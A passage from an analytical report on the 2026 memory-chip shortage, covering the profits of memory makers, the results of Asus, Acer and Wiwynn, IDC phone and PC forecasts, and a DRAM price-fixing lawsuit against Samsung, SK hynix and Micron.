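| Micron (quarter to 26 February) | 16.5 |
| **Big three** | **78.0** |
| Nanya | 0.95 |
| ADATA | 0.39 |
| Team Group | 0.09 |
| Apacer | 0.07 |
| Macronix | 0.06 |
| **Five Taiwanese firms** | **1.6** |

The five firms together earned about 2% as much as the big three, and Nanya accounted for about three fifths of their total. SK hynix, the only one of these companies that clearly failed to beat its 2025 profit, earned about 16 times as much as all five combined.

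## Asus, Acer and Wiwynn: the same prices on the buyers' accounts

Three Taiwanese companies that buy memory had very different first quarters. Asus and Acer sell PCs under their own names, and Asus also has a fast-growing business in AI servers. Wiwynn builds servers for cloud companies. The table uses the results that Wiwynn (2026) and Acer (2026) released on 7 May, and Borecraft's *Asus posts record Q1 on AI server tailwind, but profit drops 8%* for Asus. Amounts are in billions of NT dollars, and changes are from a year earlier.

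| | Asus | Acer | Wiwynn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 194.05 (US$6.2 billion) | 72.42 (about US$2.3 billion) | 276.51 (about US$8.8 billion) |
| Change in revenue | +44% | +18.1% | +62.0% |
| Gross margin | 13.8% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| Operating profit | 10.5 | 0.80 | about 17.4 |
| Net profit | 9.8 | 0.70 | 14.11 |
| Change in net profit | −23% | +36.3% | +44.1% |

Asus's revenue here is its brand revenue, which excludes some subsidiaries. ASUS's *Announcement on the Company's Board of Directors' Resolution* (2026) reports revenue of NT$208.37 billion for the whole group.

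### Asus: record revenue, lower profit

Asus's brand revenue was a record, and its AI server revenue roughly tripled. But gross margin fell from 15.5% to 13.8%, and operating profit fell 8%. The next table uses these figures to estimate what changed Asus's net profit.

| Cause | Effect on profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Higher sales, at the old gross margin | +9.2 |
| Lower gross margin | −3.3 |
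| Higher operating expenses | −6.8 |
| Non-operating items, tax and other differences | −2.0 |
| **Change in net profit** | **−2.9** |

Memory costs mainly affect the second line. Operating expenses, which rose about 70%, took twice as much. Asus's non-operating items also fell 53%, which probably accounts for most of the NT$2.0 billion.

Even the NT$3.3 billion is only partly due to memory. Asus was also selling many more servers, which usually earn lower margins than PCs, though Borecraft calls component costs "the cleanest explanation" for the lower margin. If servers made up 15% of Asus's sales in early 2025 and earned Wiwynn's 7.6% gross margin, tripling server sales would have raised their share to 31% and cut the company's margin to 14.0% without any product becoming less profitable. Asus's servers may well earn higher margins than Wiwynn's, in which case memory accounts for more of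 the fall.

Asus raised some PC prices on 5 January, citing DRAM and NAND costs. Compared with the previous quarter, its gross margin fell by one percentage point, but its operating margin rose by 1.1 points to 5.4%. KGI's *Brighter AI server outlook in 2026F* (2026), a broker's note, attributes the rise in operating margin to higher selling prices, more high-end gaming PCs and graphics cards, and better server margins.

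Asus also had a lot of stock. Quartr's *ASUS (2357) Q1 2026 earnings summary* puts its inventory at 122 days of sales and attributes the increase to stockpiled components and delayed server orders. Many of the computers Asus sold that quarter therefore probably contained memory bought at 2025 prices.

### Acer: the case for older stock

Acer's gross profit rose 24.8%, faster than its revenue, which implies that its gross margin rose from about 10.6% to 11.2%. Acer did not explain the improvement.

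Older stock is one possibility. A PC maker can make an inventory gain as a module maker can, but a smaller one, because memory is only part of a computer's cost. For example, a hypothetical laptop sells for $100 and contains $15 of memory. If the price of memory doubles and the maker passes on the full $15 increase, the laptop sells for $115.

| | Before | New price, old memory | New price, new memory |
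|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price | $100 | $115 | $115 |
| Memory | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Other costs | $74 | $74 | $74 |
| **Gross profit** | $11 | $26 | $11 |
| Gross margin | 11% | 23% | 10% |

The last column shows that a PC maker's gross margin can fall even when customers pay the whole increase, because the same profit is a smaller share of a higher price. This may explain some of the fall in Asus's margin.

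Acer's margin rose by only 0.6 points, so if older memory helped, the gain was small. Acer may have raised its prices gradually or had little cheap memory left. Product mix could also explain the increase. Businesses other than PCs and displays supplied 34.7% of Acer's revenue, and several of its listed subsidiaries had record revenue and profit.

Acer did better than Asus because of operating expenses and non-operating items, which have little to do with the price of memory. Asus's gross profit rose about 28%, slightly more than Acer's. Older stock does not explain the difference either, since Asus had four months of inventory. Acer's net profit also grew from a very low base of about NT$515 million. If its gross margin had stayed at 10.6%, Acer would have lost more than half of its operating profit.

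April was Acer's best month in 12 years, with revenue 68.4% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices probably explain part of the increase, but KGI also noted that consumers were buying PCs early, and Asus expected lower PC sales in the second half of the year. Some of the spring's growth therefore came from purchases that would otherwise have been made later.

### Wiwynn: memory leaves the revenue figure

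Wiwynn's profit grew more slowly than its revenue, so its net margin fell from about 5.7% to 5.1%. This could happen if Wiwynn bought expensive memory and charged its customers little more than it had paid.

In April, Wiwynn moved some customers to a "procurement agency model", in which it arranges memory purchases on the customer's behalf and no longer counts the memory as its own sale. The example shows a server before and after the price of its memory doubles from $40.

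| | Ordinary sale | Ordinary sale, memory doubles | Agency model | Agency model, memory doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $140 | $60 | $60 |
| Memory cost | $40 | $80 | – | – |
| Other costs | $52 | $52 | $52 | $52 |
| **Gross profit** | $8 | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Gross margin | 8% | 5.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Removing the memory lowers revenue and costs by the same $40, so gross profit doesn't change. In practice it could change slightly, for example if Wiwynn used to add a small markup to the memory and now charges a different fee. Wiwynn expects no effect on its total profit for the year.

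April's results fit the example. Wiwynn's revenue fell 16% from March, to NT$82.73 billion, even though it shipped more server racks and its margins improved. If revenue from everything else at least held steady, the memory Wiwynn left out of its revenue was worth NT$16 billion or more, about as much as Apacer and Team Group together sold in the whole first quarter. The drop in Wiwynn's monthly revenue did not mean that demand for AI servers had fallen.

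The memory still has to be paid for, and the bill goes to the cloud companies.

### Fewer cheap phones and PCs

IDC published a new forecast on 2 December, and *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reported it the next day. The average prices for 2025 and 2026 and the PC total for 2025 are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
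| Smartphone shipments | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PC shipments | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

On these figures, buyers will spend about 11% more on smartphones in 2026 than in 2025 and buy 14% fewer. Shipments fell most in the third quarter, by a record 22%, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The December forecast for 2026 is for a smaller fall than the 16.7% that Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) predicted in August in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. But IDC cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

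The average price is rising both because makers are charging more and because cheap phones are disappearing from the average, as 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. A 29% rise in the average therefore does not mean that the same phone costs 29% more. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, or from 42% of the market to 19%. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) notes that this shift can raise the average even if no phone changes in price.

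The effect could be large. Suppose phones under $200 sell for $130 on average. If prices stayed at their 2025 level and only each group's share of shipments changed, the average price would rise from $455 to about $585 by 2027, which is more than half of the increase IDC forecasts. However, a phone that goes from $190 to $220 also leaves the under-$200 group, and its buyer just pays more. IDC's figures imply that shipments of phones at $200 or more will grow by about 39 million over the two years, so either some phones are rising past $200 in this way or buyers are moving to better models.

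The makers of cheap phones have the most to lose. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 21.4% in 2026 and 15.8% in 2027, while iPhone shipments fall only 2.8% in 2027. Some Chinese phone makers reportedly refused the memory price increase that Samsung proposed for the third quarter (Farooqui, 2026, *Chinese phone makers are rejecting Samsung's latest memory price increase*).

The PC market is changing in a similar way. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026), two IDC analysts, expected higher prices to increase the value of PC sales by 1.6% in 2026, to $274 billion, despite the shortage. They said the era of bargain PCs was over for now. IDC expects PC prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027, and no relief until the second half of 2028. It advises people who need a laptop to buy one this holiday season, when some models with 16 GB of memory still cost less than $500.

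### Scarcity or market power

Apple blamed memory and storage costs when it raised iPad and Mac prices in 2026. A lawsuit filed in California on 25 June cites those increases as evidence of harm to consumers, according to *三星美光SK海力士遭控操縱記憶體價格 面臨反壟斷集體訴訟* (何, 2026). The plaintiffs, 17 consumers and small businesses, accuse Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. They want to represent other buyers in a class action.

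The three chipmakers asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it a "repackaged version" of one they had already won, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of that earlier case, which concerned supply in 2016–2018, in 2022. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) recounts that Samsung and SK hynix pleaded guilty to taking part in a DRAM cartel between 1998 and 2002, though this does not show that they did it again.

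On 14 November Judge Noël Wise let the new case proceed. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. American law allows competitors to watch each other and make the same move, as long as each decides for itself. The plaintiffs had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they had to point to behavior that would make little sense without one. At this stage the judge had to assume their factual allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that the companies conspired.

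The judge agreed with the companies that the move to HBM proved nothing by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. She was more persuaded by what allegedly followed. All three companies committed to long-term HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of conventional DRAM. Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, and none of the three expanded conventional DRAM capacity much despite record prices. The plaintiffs also allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories.

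Some of this has an innocent explanation. No factory begun when prices started rising sharply could have been finished by June 2026. Micron could close Crucial without making fewer chips, since it could sell the same chips to other customers.

The DDR4 allegation is harder to dismiss. All three companies allegedly decided between April and June 2025 to stop making DDR4, while many customers still needed it. They told the court that they had left the market at different times and feared Chinese competition, but the judge found that they gave no adequate reason for such a sudden, coordinated exit. Weak DDR4 prices at the start of 2025 gave each company a reason to leave on its own. Yet Nanya's profits a year later show how lucrative older DRAM had become, and a company that expected its rivals to leave had a good reason to stay.

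The judge gave particular weight to the allegation that all three memory makers began asking buyers nearly identical questions in January 2026. According to TechSpot, the questions were about how buyers planned to use the memory. The companies pointed to the AI boom, but the judge replied that it had started years earlier. However, the shortage became acute only in late 2025, and suppliers had reason to check for hoarding and inflated orders. That could explain why all three started vetting customers at about the same time, but not why their questions were so similar.

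The record profits can't show whether the three largest suppliers used market power. A shortage raises prices whether or not suppliers planned it, and Nanya, which is not a defendant and is far too small to control prices, earned a margin similar to Micron's. Evidence of market power would have to come from how those three suppliers decided what to produce.

Governments are also investigating, but the inquiries reported so far don't directly test the plaintiffs' claim. *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that South Korean prosecutors raided the three companies' local offices on 15 July over alleged price-fixing. Those companies supply chips that connect processors to memory, not the memory itself. In November, *USTR：2026年报告称三星SK海力士占全球内存70%、NAND超51%* (199IT, 2026) reported that the US Trade Representative had named Samsung and SK hynix in a report under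 Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices. The report put their combined share at 70% of DRAM and more than 51% of NAND. A large market share makes collusion easier but is not evidence of it.

SEMI, an industry group whose members include all three suppliers, warned senior American officials in a letter that interfering with prices or capacity could make the shortage worse, according to TechNews' *記憶體荒延燒，SEMI 聯手美光、三星、SK 海力士警告美國政府* (2026). SEMI's members benefit from high prices, but a price cap would not produce more chips in the short run and could weaken the incentive to build factories.

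The three companies must answer the complaint by 7 December, and the first case management conference is due on 12 January 2027. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents about the DDR4 decision and the customer questionnaires.
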